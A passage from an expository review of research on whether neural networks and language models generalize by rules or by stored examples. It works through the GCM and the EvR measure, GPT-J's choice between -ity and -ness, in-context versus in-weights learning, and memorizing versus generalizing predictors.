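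In the zero-shot condition, both training items are diamonds, so only color distinguishes them. The green circle's similarity is 0.25 to the dax and 0.0625 to the fep, so similarity predicts the label "dax" with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80. The rule predicts "dax" with probability 1. This condition checks that the learner has picked up the color difference and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

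Partial exposure adds a purple circle to the zero-shot examples. For a rule learner, this is further evidence that shape doesn't matter, since feps now come in both shapes, and the rule stays the same. In the GCM, the purple circle is a fep that shares the test item's shape, so the total similarity to feps rises to 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 and the probability of "dax" falls to 0.25/0.5625 = 0.44.

The GCM's exact prediction depends on how often each item appears. Dasgupta and colleagues kept the two categories the same size in their experiments, so green diamonds made up half of the training data and the two kinds of fep a quarter each. Doubling the weight of the dax raises the prediction to 0.5/0.8125, or 0.62, which is still well below the 0.80 in the zero-shot condition.

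They define two measures from the accuracy A on the held-out combination:

Feature-level bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

Exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, when the learner always follows the distractor, to 0.5, when it always follows the feature that defines the category. EvR is near 0 for a rule learner and grows as the extra examples hurt performance more. If the GCM's answers are drawn at random from its probabilities, its EvR is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18 with equal categories. But if the GCM always gave its more probable answer, it would answer "dax" in both conditions and its EvR would be 0. EvR detects the difference only if it is large enough to change some answers, so a low EvR is weaker evidence than a high one.

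### Checking the measure on known learners

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried EvR on learners whose workings they knew. They generated four clusters of points in a plane, one for each combination of the two features, and held one cluster out for testing. The horizontal position determined the category, and the vertical position was the distractor. Neither feature was easier to learn, so accuracy in cue conflict was at chance.

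A linear classifier, which separates the categories with a single straight line, had an EvR of zero. Adding the product of the two features as a third input let the classifier respond to combinations and made its EvR clearly positive. A penalty that shrinks all the coefficients then lowered the EvR, and one that pushes unneeded coefficients to exactly zero reduced it to zero.

The model of exemplar-based learning was a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the category of a new point from the categories of the training points, giving nearby points more influence. Its *lengthscale* sets how far that influence reaches, so a short lengthscale resembles a high sensitivity in the GCM. The Gaussian process had a high EvR, which rose as the lengthscale shortened.

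Small neural networks fell in between. EvR rose when the hidden layer grew from 2 units to 16, but it did not rise further in a network with four layers of four units.

### What networks did with text and faces

In the text task, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The distractor was whether the review contained the word "film". In partial exposure, half of the training reviews with one sentiment contained "film", and none of those with the other sentiment did. The test reviews had this second sentiment and contained "film".

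After zero-shot training, the network got 84% of the test examples right, so it could handle a word it had never seen. After partial exposure it got 30.1% right, which gives an EvR of 0.54. In cue conflict it got 19.7% right, a feature-level bias of −0.3, which means "film" was much easier for it to learn than sentiment.

Because the network strongly preferred one feature, its EvR is hard to interpret without a model such as the GCM, which can combine the two measures. If we treat accuracies as choice probabilities, the zero-shot score implies a similarity of 0.19 between reviews that differ only in sentiment. The cue-conflict score then implies a similarity of 0.047 between reviews that differ only on "film". These values correspond to a sensitivity of 4.7, with 65% of the attention on "film". With no further adjustment, they predict an accuracy of 31.9% in partial exposure, close to the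 observed 30.1%. A rule learner would score about 84% there, because only sentiment fits all the training reviews. One successful prediction from three averages is modest support for the GCM, but it shows that a preference for "film" and similarity on both features can account for a score far below chance.

The third task used photographs of celebrities, with six pairs of attributes such as "male" and "mouth open". Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks with 10, 18 or 34 layers and six different widths, 30 times each, and kept those that reached at least 75% accuracy on familiar combinations. EvR was not reliably negative for any pair, and it did not depend on the networks' size. It varied with feature-level bias, but the fitted line gave a positive EvR at zero bias.

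The effect can make extra data harmful. Blond men are rare in this collection. A network trained to tell men from women classified 60.2% of the blond men correctly when its training data included blond women, and 75.1% when the researchers removed those pictures. For a network trained to recognize blond hair, removing the men with other hair colors raised accuracy on blond men from 49.8% to 68.2%.

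Partial exposure also creates a correlation between the distractor and the category (0.58), since every circle in training is a fep. To test whether this correlation explained the drop in accuracy, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on other mixtures with the same correlation. The drop largely disappeared, so the correlation alone does not determine the result. But those mixtures included some examples of the combination that partial exposure holds out, which should help almost any learner. With the mixture they used for the photographs, a quarter of the daxes would be green circles, and the GCM's probability of "dax" would rise from 0.62 to 0.67.

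### Tests since 2022

These results come from small networks that learned each task from scratch. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to Transformers, and *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) studied a related question, how language models form new words. According to *LECAT* (2026), how language models acquire and flexibly use category knowledge is underexplored.

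Another test removes the examples that a similarity-based learner would need. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained language models to add two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held out a random 30% of the sums, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got all of them right. They then held out a square of sums, those in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. This removed only 441 of about 10,000 sums, so the model had more training data than before. It still did well near the edges of the square, where it had seen similar sums, but failed in the middle. The same pattern of failure appeared in four other mathematical tasks, and in addition with the larger Llama-2-7B. When the square was half as wide, GPT-2 made no errors.

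The pattern of failures changed when the models wrote out the addition digit by digit. They could then solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 and a carried 1 in the tens column, a step that no training sum included. This looks more like following a procedure with a missing entry in its table of digit sums than comparing whole problems. Hu and colleagues still count it as case-based, because the models did not extend what they knew about carrying to the new combination. They define the term behaviorally, calling a model case-based if removing similar training cases hurts its answers. They state that they don't mean a system that retrieves stored cases from a database.

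### Rules that look like examples, and examples that look like rules

The GCM can reproduce the color rule. Suppose all its attention weight is on color, so that a mismatch in shape doesn't reduce similarity, and its sensitivity is 6. A green diamond then has a similarity of 1 to the green circle and of exp(−6), or about 0.0025, to any purple object. With one copy of each training item, the probability of "dax" is 0.998 in zero shot and 0.995 in partial exposure. EvR is practically zero, although the model stores every example and uses all of them for each answer.

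These settings are plausible because GCM researchers commonly assume that people learn to attend to the features that improve their accuracy. In partial exposure, color sorts the training items perfectly and shape does not, so a learner that adjusted its attention this way would classify items much as the rule does. A low EvR therefore counts against an exemplar model that spreads its attention over both features, but not against exemplar models in general.

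A high EvR also doesn't show that a network stores examples. The classifier with the product term stores only a few coefficients and none of its training points, yet it had a positive EvR. The Gaussian process always uses all its training points, yet its EvR fell as its lengthscale grew. EvR tracks how many features affect the answer, and Dasgupta and colleagues define exemplar bias as a preference for using many features over few. Their finding that networks are exemplar-based therefore means that the networks prefer to use many features.

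Tests of learning over time have had a similar problem. Jian and Manning tracked GPT-2's word predictions during training. Predictions for verbs from different classes, such as "give" and "walk", began to differ about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs of the same class, such as "give" and "sell". They concluded that the model learns abstract classes before the usage of individual verbs.

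Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same criteria to simulated learners that only count which words follow each verb. These learners share nothing between verbs and have no classes. To smooth its estimates, each learner starts with k imaginary sightings of every word after every verb. Differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs with k at 0.1 or below, while class differences appeared first in 70% of runs with k at 1. A large k makes the learner react slowly to any single observation, which suppresses chance differences between verbs early in training. The order of appearance therefore depends on how strongly a learner reacts to single observations, and it cannot show whether the learner has abstract classes.

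Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the distinction is well defined for neural networks, where the same weights encode both what is particular to a verb and what it shares with other verbs. Learning how "give" behaves includes learning most of what makes it similar to "sell". This is a reason to use "rule" and "exemplar" to describe a network's strategy, which can be tested, rather than two kinds of storage.

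### Items that could tell them apart

Testing more combinations of two shapes and two colors won't separate the color rule from a GCM that attends only to color, because the two give nearly the same answer to every item. Changing how often the examples appear could separate them. With a sensitivity of 6, about 400 purple examples for every green one would lower the GCM's probability of answering "dax" for the green circle to 0.50, while a strict rule would still give "dax". But a rule learner that also favored the more common label would become less likely to answer "dax" too.

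Training examples that include an exception to the rule are more informative. Suppose hue runs from 1 (green) to 10 (purple). The daxes have hues of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the feps have hues of 6, 7, 9 and 10. A learner could follow the rule "above 5 is a fep" and memorize 8 as an exception. It would then call a new object with a hue of 8.2 a fep. A GCM with all its attention on hue and a sensitivity of 3 per step would answer "dax" with a probability of 0.82, because the exception is the nearest example. Both would answer "fep" at a hue of 9.5, which is farther from the exception, so only the GCM changes its answer for new objects near 8.

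This comparison may not separate the two strategies, because a rule learner might treat the exception as covering everything close to 8. Testing several distances from 8 helps, because an exemplar model predicts a gradual decline that also depends on the neighboring feps, while a learner with a rule and a fixed zone around the exception should switch abruptly.

An experiment can also test the learner on items far from those it trained on. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people who had learned a rule they could put into words applied it to stimuli unlike any they had trained on. Learning did not transfer when the boundary between categories was hard to put into words. Successful transfer is evidence that the learner does not compare items on all their features. But if the new items differ from the training items only on an irrelevant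 feature, a GCM that ignores this feature will transfer as well as a rule.

Researchers can also change a network's training data, which they can't do with a person's past. They could train two copies of the network on data that differ only in the label of one example and see which answers change. If only the answers for very similar inputs change, that would suggest the network relies on that example. Hu and colleagues' missing squares are a large-scale version of this idea. The result still wouldn't show that the network stores the example, because changing one label can also alter a smooth function fitted to the data only near that example.

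### The same problem in human category learning

*Rule-based extrapolation* (2008) recounts that Erickson and Kruschke tested people with the exception design and found that they extended a rule even to new items that most resembled a known exception. In their 1998 experiment, people sorted rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. Two new items were equally far from the rule's boundary, but one was closer to an exception. People put the closer one in the exception's category 11% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, so resemblance to the exception barely mattered.

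However, the display had also shown each rectangle's measurements as printed numbers, which may have changed what people found similar. When the experiment was repeated without the numbers, the figures were 34% and 4%, as an exemplar model would predict. In this version, the GCM explained 97.3% of the variation in people's answers with three free parameters, while a hybrid of rules and examples explained 98.5% but needed eight. The gap had been much larger with the numbers shown, when the GCM explained 89.9% and the hybrid 97.7%.

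*Rule-based extrapolation* reports a new experiment in which people again extended the rule near an exception. Other researchers had modified an exemplar model to handle such results, but it failed to fit the new data, and a hybrid model did better. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* concludes that the two theories often make the same predictions but can be told apart. It also concludes that people use both strategies, relying on rules when items are easy to confuse and on stored examples when items are distinct.

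*Ignore Similarity If You Can* examines an experiment in which similarity to earlier examples still affected people's responses, even though they had a perfectly predictive rule and received constant feedback. An experiment could test for the same influence in a network by comparing its responses to new items that the rule treats alike but that differ in their similarity to training examples.

Some psychologists now estimate the balance between the two processes instead of choosing one. *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments* describes a model in which a person's predicted judgment is α times the similarity-based prediction plus (1 − α) times the rule-based one. An α of 0.5 could mean that the person blends the two on every trial or uses each half the time. The average judgment is the same in both cases, although the spread of repeated judgments can differ.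 The researchers combine the fitted model with eye tracking, which gives them evidence about the process beyond what the judgments provide.

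## Does a language model form new words by rule or by analogy?

English has two common endings for turning an adjective into a noun, -ity and -ness. Someone who meets the invented adjective "friquish" will almost certainly call the quality "friquishness". She may be applying a rule that adjectives in -ish take -ness, or she may be copying words she knows, such as "selfishness" and "foolishness". A language model could do either. If its training text is public, researchers can look up every word it has seen, which they can't do for a person.

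Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues did so in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, which they posted in November 2024 and published in PNAS in May 2025. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with six billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They trained a rule learner and an exemplar model on the adjective-noun pairs in the Pile, then compared both models' choices with GPT-J's on invented adjectives that do not appear in the Pile.

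This study trained both cognitive models on the text that GPT-J learned from, then tested how well they predicted GPT-J's choices. Unlike the studies described so far, it did not fit the models to the network's answers, so a more flexible model had no advantage and the comparison needs no penalty for flexibility, such as the one in BIC. However, the rule learner used its default settings and the exemplar model used settings from earlier linguistic studies, so a poor match may be due to those settings.

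### A rule learner and an exemplar model

The rule learner is the Minimal Generalization Learner, or MGL. Albright and Hayes (2002), in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, designed it to learn how English verbs form their past tense. It starts with one rule for each pair of present and past forms, such as "add a t sound after *miss*" and "add a t sound after *press*". When two rules make the same change, the MGL merges them into a new rule that keeps whatever their contexts share, here a final s sound and some properties of the vowel before it. Repeating this over a whole vocabulary produces a long list of rules, from very narrow to very broad.

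The MGL then scores each rule. The rule's *scope* n is the number of training words it applies to, and its *hits* are the words it gets right. Being right 990 times out of 1,000 is better evidence than being right 5 times out of 5, so the MGL lowers the score of rules with a small scope:

confidence = p − z × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p = (hits + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With z = 1, the rule with 5 hits out of 5 gets a confidence of 0.79 and the one with 990 out of 1,000 gets 0.99. For a new word, the MGL uses the matching rule with the highest confidence.

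The exemplar model is the GCM. Its two categories are -ity and -ness, and it measures similarity by how the words sound. It always picks the ending with the larger total similarity.

Both models can count the training words by *type* or by *token*. Counting by type counts each different word once, however often it occurs, while counting by token counts every occurrence. The choice can change which ending is more common. Among nouns formed from adjectives in -ous, the Pile contains 2,450 types in -ness and 1,372 in -ity. But the -ity nouns occur more than twice as often on average, so they have more tokens, about 7.5 million against 5.9 million.

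### What GPT-J did with "pepulative"

The two models make the same predictions for regular endings. Every -ish adjective in the training pairs takes -ness, so a rule for -ish and a comparison with similar adjectives both give "friquishness". Endings such as -ive are more useful for distinguishing the models, because "passive" gives "passivity" but "effective" usually gives "effectiveness". For these endings, a broad rule and a comparison with close neighbors can predict different nouns.

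Hofmann and colleagues used a program to generate 50 adjectives for each of four endings, two regular (-able and -ish) and two variable (-ive and -ous). They gave GPT-J 12 prompts per adjective and compared the total probabilities of the two possible nouns. Some prompts were instructions to convert the adjective, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and others showed only the adjective. Four left out the adjective and only introduced the noun, as in "Noun:".

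One of the invented adjectives was "pepulative". For real adjectives in -lative, the Pile has 88 different nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness, so a rule "add -ity after -lative" would be right for 77% of them. The MGL used a broader rule, "add -ity after -tive", because that rule had the highest confidence whether the model counted types or tokens. The GCM also chose -ity when it counted types, but it chose "pepulativeness" when it counted tokens.

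The reason is that several close neighbors of "pepulative" have very frequent nouns in -ness. For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" 26 times, so "manipulative" supports both endings equally when counted by type but supports -ness by 59 to 1 when counted by token. GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness".

The table shows how often each model agreed with GPT-J, averaged over the prompts. An asterisk marks a score significantly worse than the best one in its row.

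| Ending | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | MGL, types | MGL, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | .658* | .662 | .622* | .688 |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | .657* | .613* | .610* | .703 |

All four models tie in the first two rows because they always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J broke the -ish pattern only twice in 600 choices, with "turgeishity" and "prienishity". It was less regular with -able, where it chose -ness about 11% of the time. A model that always picks the more likely ending cannot explain those choices. Comparing GPT-J's probabilities with the GCM's might explain them, if the exceptions were adjectives whose neighbors support -ity less strongly.

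On the two variable endings, -ive and -ous, the cognitive models agreed with one another on only 54% of the adjectives, so almost half of the adjectives could help tell the models apart. The token-based GCM matched GPT-J most closely on both endings. Its lead over the next-best model was about one adjective in 50 for -ive and two in 50 for -ous.

### Word frequency as evidence against rules

These results leave room for a *dual-mechanism* account, in which GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for variable ones. Linguists have proposed such accounts for people, in which speakers store "rotate" in memory but not "rotated", because they can form "rotated" by rule whenever they need it. How often a regular form has occurred should then not affect how it is produced.

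GPT-J has memorized many individual nouns. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on 48,995 real adjectives with ten endings, and for 89.5% of them it assigned a higher probability to the noun that is more frequent in the Pile. The figure was 84.2% even for adjectives ending in -ive, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun.

To look for signs of memory in the regular classes, they took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They defined GPT-J's confidence as the log-probability of that noun minus that of the other, and compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for all ten endings, including completely regular ones such as -ish, and under all 12 prompts.

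The percentage increase in confidence was smaller for the regular endings. The degree to which a class mixes -ity and -ness accounted for 75% of the variance in the increase. Hofmann and colleagues see this gradient as a sign of analogy, because when all of a word's neighbors take the same ending, they determine the choice and the word's own frequency adds little.

Part of the gradient, however, may come from measuring the increase as a percentage of starting confidence. GPT-J starts out more confident about regular endings, so the same absolute increase is a smaller percentage for them. For example, an increase of 2 units is 50% of a starting value of 4 but only 20% of a starting value of 10. This does not affect the finding that frequency matters for regular endings at all.

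### People and GPT-4

Earlier research concluded that people extend a word pattern according to the number of different words, or types, that follow it. Hofmann and colleagues had 22 native English speakers choose between the two nouns, with 11 judgments per adjective, and treated the majority choice as the human answer. They also prompted GPT-4, a 2023 model, to choose a noun, because they could not obtain its probabilities. The table shows agreement with people on the variable endings.

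| Ending | MGL, types | MGL, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | .720 | .680 | .760 | .700 | .632 | .440 |
| -ous | .560 | .520 | .640 | .520 | .503 | .400 |

The type-based GCM matched people best, and the two language models matched them worst. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people abstract away from individual occurrences of existing words when they form new ones, and that language models do not. They add that GPT-4 seems even less human-like than GPT-J.

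The human judges disagreed too much to support that last point. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was .899 for -ish but only .096 for -ive and .054 for -ous, so many of the majorities must have been narrow. Someone who tossed a coin for 50 adjectives would score between 36% and 64% about 97% of the time, and all four of the language models' scores fall in that range. The type-based GCM's 76% on -ive is above it, so people's choices had some pattern. But the GCM's lead over the type-based MGL is only two adjectives for -ive and four for -ous.

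GPT-4's choices also fit the analogy account less well than GPT-J's did. The token-based GCM agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of the -ous adjectives, slightly more than the token-based MGL's 76%. On the -ive adjectives, the token-based GCM agreed on only 50% and the other three models did worse, so none of the four predicts GPT-4's choices there. The change of method may partly explain the poorer fit, because a language model's answer to a question can differ from the preference in its probabilities.

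A separate test used rare words made of familiar parts, such as "precancellation". People rate these words as more familiar than equally rare words without recognizable parts, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. Hofmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-J's vocabulary is organized around tokens. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-J is trained to match a word's probability to how often the word occurs, and people rating familiarity are not trying to do that.

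### Do the results refute rules?

The evidence from invented adjectives is too weak to refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules to form these nouns, although Hofmann and colleagues say that their findings refute it. For -ive, the token-based MGL's score of .662 was not significantly worse than the GCM's .688. The way of counting also matters as much as the kind of model. The GCM, the analogy model, matches GPT-J better than the MGL only when both count tokens. When both count types, the MGL matches better, by .658 to .622 for -ive and .657 to .610 for -ous.

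They can answer that tokens are the natural choice for a network that learns from every occurrence of a word. They can also point out that the type-based MGL is significantly worse on both endings and that the token-based MGL is nine points worse on -ous.

Even the best cognitive model fails to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices on the variable endings, where random guessing would miss half. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models with each other but did not test absolute fit. Some misses are unavoidable, because the cognitive models give one answer per adjective while GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt. Reporting how often GPT-J gives the same answer across prompts would show how much is left to explain. The GCM also compares sounds, while GPT-J processes words as chunks of spelling, so words that are similar for one may not be similar for the other.

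More fundamentally, the MGL and the GCM are only two of many possible models. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) had already compared them on human past tenses and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the GCM favored implausible forms because of single, very similar words. The same sensitivity to a few close neighbors helped the GCM predict GPT-J's "pepulativeness".

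*The English past tense* disputes Albright and Hayes's verdict on analogy, using a different analogical model by the linguist Royal Skousen. Albright and Hayes had tried Skousen's model in their earlier work and found no settings that matched their data well. If the human debate depends on the choice of analogical model, the result for GPT-J may depend on the choice of rule model.

Frequency effects do not require a store of examples either. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) uses a learner that adjusts association strengths rather than applying a list of rules or storing examples, and frequent words can dominate its learning.

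Hofmann and colleagues mention that a language model might memorize examples but generalize only by rules. Such a model would be more confident about "selfishness" than about a rare noun in -ness because it remembers "selfishness", but it would still use a rule to form "friquishness". The frequency results count against theories in which regular forms are never stored, but they cannot rule out this combination of memory and rules because they concern words GPT-J has already seen. Only the results for invented adjectives bear on it, and all the cognitive models tie on the regular ones.

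Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, found both rule-like behavior and frequency effects in BERT. They tested whether BERT chose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run". On nonsensical sentences, BERT chose the wrong form 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% of the time when they never had. A learner that relied on remembered word pairs would have had to guess on the second group.

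Wei and colleagues then trained new copies of BERT and controlled how often 60 verbs appeared in the training text. The models made more errors on rarer verbs. Probes of the activations suggested that this was because BERT often had not learned which form of a rare verb was singular and which was plural. These errors and errors about the subject accounted for most of the wrong answers, as we would expect if BERT applied a correct rule to words it had sometimes misclassified.

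A second frequency effect did not fit this explanation. When one form of a verb was much more common than the other, BERT tended to choose the common form even where it was wrong, although the probe could still identify the verb's number. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether this preference was overriding a rule or BERT had no rule.

Hofmann and colleagues object that agreement is so regular that analogy predicts the same success on new pairs. This is a fair objection to treating BERT's accuracy as proof of a rule, but it does not make frequency effects proof that BERT has no rule.

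The dispute is partly about what a rule is. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) defines rules as insensitive to similarity and frequency, and argues that human language is not built on them. On this definition, any frequency effect counts against rules almost automatically. The MGL's rules are more flexible, since their confidence depends on how many words support them, and a token-based MGL also takes word frequency into account. Weissweiler and colleagues allow for rule-like patterns as a limiting case of more flexible ones, which is close to what Hofmann and colleagues say about -ish.

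### Evidence from newer models

GPT-J and GPT-4 are old models, and most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-J. The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, extends the finding to ChatGPT in its headline. It also stresses the similarity to people, although the study reports that language models rely on how often words occur (tokens) rather than, as people do, on how many different words there are (types).

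Much of the later research on other word patterns uses regular ones. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) tested language models on Arabic, which forms words by fitting a root of consonants into a pattern of vowels. GPT-4o scored highest on both real and invented roots, while most of the other models did much worse on invented roots than on real ones. The study suggests that GPT-4o applies rules instead of recalling words. Good performance on invented roots rules out simple recall but not analogy, because similar real words would lead to the same answers if the pattern is regular.

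Word order in familiar phrases is evidence of how closely newer models follow their training text. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examined pairs with a conventional order, such as "salt and pepper". The models reliably preferred the order that is more common in text, but they matched the strength of that preference less consistently. A model that simply tracked token counts should match both.

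The clearest rule-like result is for the choice between "a" and "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes experiments with artificial word vectors in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. These vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the nearest real word, compared with about 0.7 for real words. Moving them along one internal direction, from words that start with a consonant toward words that start with a vowel, switched the choice from "a" to "an" for most of them. The choice therefore depended on a single property and needed no close neighbor. However, a GCM that attends only to the first sound would behave the same way. The choice between "a" and "an" is also far more regular than the formation of nouns from adjectives in -ive.

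## Does the strategy depend on training and on where the information is held?

GPT-J could form "friquishness" only because training on a large amount of text had adjusted its weights. This is *in-weights learning*. Each training example changes the weights slightly, and whatever the network keeps from the example is stored in them. A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. If the prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and ends with "Kenya:", the model will probably continue with "Nairobi". The examples change only the activations, not the weights, so their effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

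For an exemplar model, the difference determines which examples count as stored. They could be the training data, the prompt or both.

### Rules from the weights, similarity from the prompt

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of learning with the partial-exposure test, which holds out the green circle. Each item was a list of 64 numbers. The first half carried one feature and the second half the other, so neither feature was easier to learn. A 12-layer Transformer read 12 labeled items and then had to label one more.

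To test in-weights learning, the researchers kept the labels fixed throughout training and filled the prompt with examples that didn't help. The models from all ten training runs gave the held-out combination the label that the rule predicts.

To test in-context learning, they first trained the network on prompts with three kinds of item, four copies of each, and reassigned the labels at random for every prompt so that the network could get the answer only from the prompt. When they put the partial-exposure examples in the prompt, the network split its answers evenly between the labels of the item that shared the first feature and the item that shared the second. A third label in the prompt let them distinguish this from random guessing.

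Chan and colleagues argue that this training favored neither strategy, because both solve the training prompts. But the item to be labeled always belonged to one of the three kinds in the prompt, so the network could succeed by comparing whole items and never gained by ignoring a feature. When they trained it on prompts whose correct answer always followed the rule, it applied the rule to new prompts too. The difference in strategy between information in the weights and information in the prompt therefore came from one particular training method.

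Chan and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt contained red triangles and red squares labeled "hib" and blue squares labeled "fep", with each example repeated six times in shuffled order, and the model had to label a blue triangle. Control prompts left out the red square, which made color and shape equally predictive of the label. They measured rule use as how much more often the model followed the predictive feature than it did in the control. A GCM with fixed attention predicts no increase.

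The model preferred color in the control condition, but its use of the predictive feature increased whether that feature was color or shape. The increase was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model and almost absent in a 1-billion-parameter one. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains rule-like patterns that only larger models pick up. Adding layers to the network trained on number lists did not make it more rule-based. As with EvR, an exemplar model that shifts its attention could produce the same result.

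### Later comparisons

Later studies do not support a general link between holding information in the weights and following rules. Hu and colleagues trained models to add numbers, so what the models learned was held in their weights, but they still failed on sums far from any they had seen.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, found nearly the reverse of the pattern in Chan's small networks. They trained a network on many sorting tasks with one-feature rules, then gave it a new task with 32 of the 64 possible items labeled in the prompt. The network sorted the other items well when one feature determined the category, but struggled when the boundary ran diagonally and both features mattered. It could still learn the diagonal boundary through further training of its weights. In a second task, each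 colored animal had a position on a grid. Networks with this kind of preparation could use prompt examples of a color and an animal to infer the position of a new combination of the two, which ordinary in-weights learning failed to do.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in the prompt or by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on new data. Some facts gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The prompt's advantage was smaller for facts made of nonsense words, and minimal for questions about a category when the data gave only one fact about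 that category.

The newest comparison, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers taught the models invented languages whose strings followed a grammar, either by fine-tuning or through the prompt, then checked whether the models gave grammatical strings higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuned models usually did better on the language they had learned, but the two methods did equally well on other languages. Models trained either way assigned similar probabilities to the same strings when they had only partly learned a language, but the probabilities diverged as the models improved. Larger models did better only when they learned from the prompt, which fits the effect of size that Chan and colleagues found.

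None of these later studies fitted rule and exemplar models to the answers, so better generalization from the prompt is not in itself evidence that a network used a rule. The experiments by Chan and Russin do show that how a network uses its prompt depends on what it was trained to do with earlier prompts.

### A memorizing and a generalizing predictor

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, wrote a formula for how a network's strategy changes during training. Their simplest task uses D urns of colored balls, where D is the *task diversity*. Each urn has its own mix of colors, drawn so that every mix is equally likely. To make a training sequence, they pick an urn at random and draw balls from it, putting each ball back. A small Transformer learns to predict the next ball.

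They compare the network with two ideal strategies. The *memorizing predictor* is given the contents of the D training urns and predicts as if the sequence came from one of them. Suppose there are two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the sequence so far is red, red, blue. The first urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the second with probability 0.009, so the first is nine times as likely to be the source (0.9 versus 0.1). The predicted probability of red is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

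The *generalizing predictor* ignores the training urns and treats every mix as equally likely beforehand. It adds 1 to the count of each color, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60 for red.

The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns but can fail badly on a new one. After 60 reds in 100 draws, it would predict red with a probability of 0.90, because no training urn is closer to 60% red, while the generalizing predictor would give 0.60.

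In the second task, linear regression, the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network predicts the output for a new input. The memorizing predictor chooses among the D equations from training, and the generalizing predictor estimates an equation from the pairs in the prompt. In the third task, classification, the network labels a noisy copy of an item in the prompt. The memorizing predictor compares the copy only with the training items, while the generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the prompt. Both give more weight to the labels of closer items, much as the GCM does, so "memorizing" and "generalizing" don't correspond to "exemplar" and "rule".

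In all three tasks, networks trained on few urns, equations or items came to behave like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With intermediate numbers, the networks first generalized and later memorized, so they got worse at new tasks as training went on.

### How training shifts the weighting

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors, M (memorizing) and G (generalizing):

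prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−η))

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

The weight w is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, and η is the logarithm of its posterior odds. By Bayes' rule, η is the evidence from the training data plus the preference before any data.

The evidence depends on ΔL, how much worse the generalizing predictor does on an average training sequence. An ideal learner would collect N × ΔL of evidence from N sequences. Networks learn less from each successive sequence, and their loss typically falls toward its final value as A/N^α. Summing these terms over N training steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so the formula replaces N with γN^(1−α), where the constant γ converts the total into an effective number of sequences.

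The derivation is weak here because the formula needs a single γ for both predictors, which is a reasonable assumption but does not follow from the power law. It defines γ as A divided by the loss of the predictor in question. If each predictor had its own γ, the losses would cancel and no evidence would favor either one.

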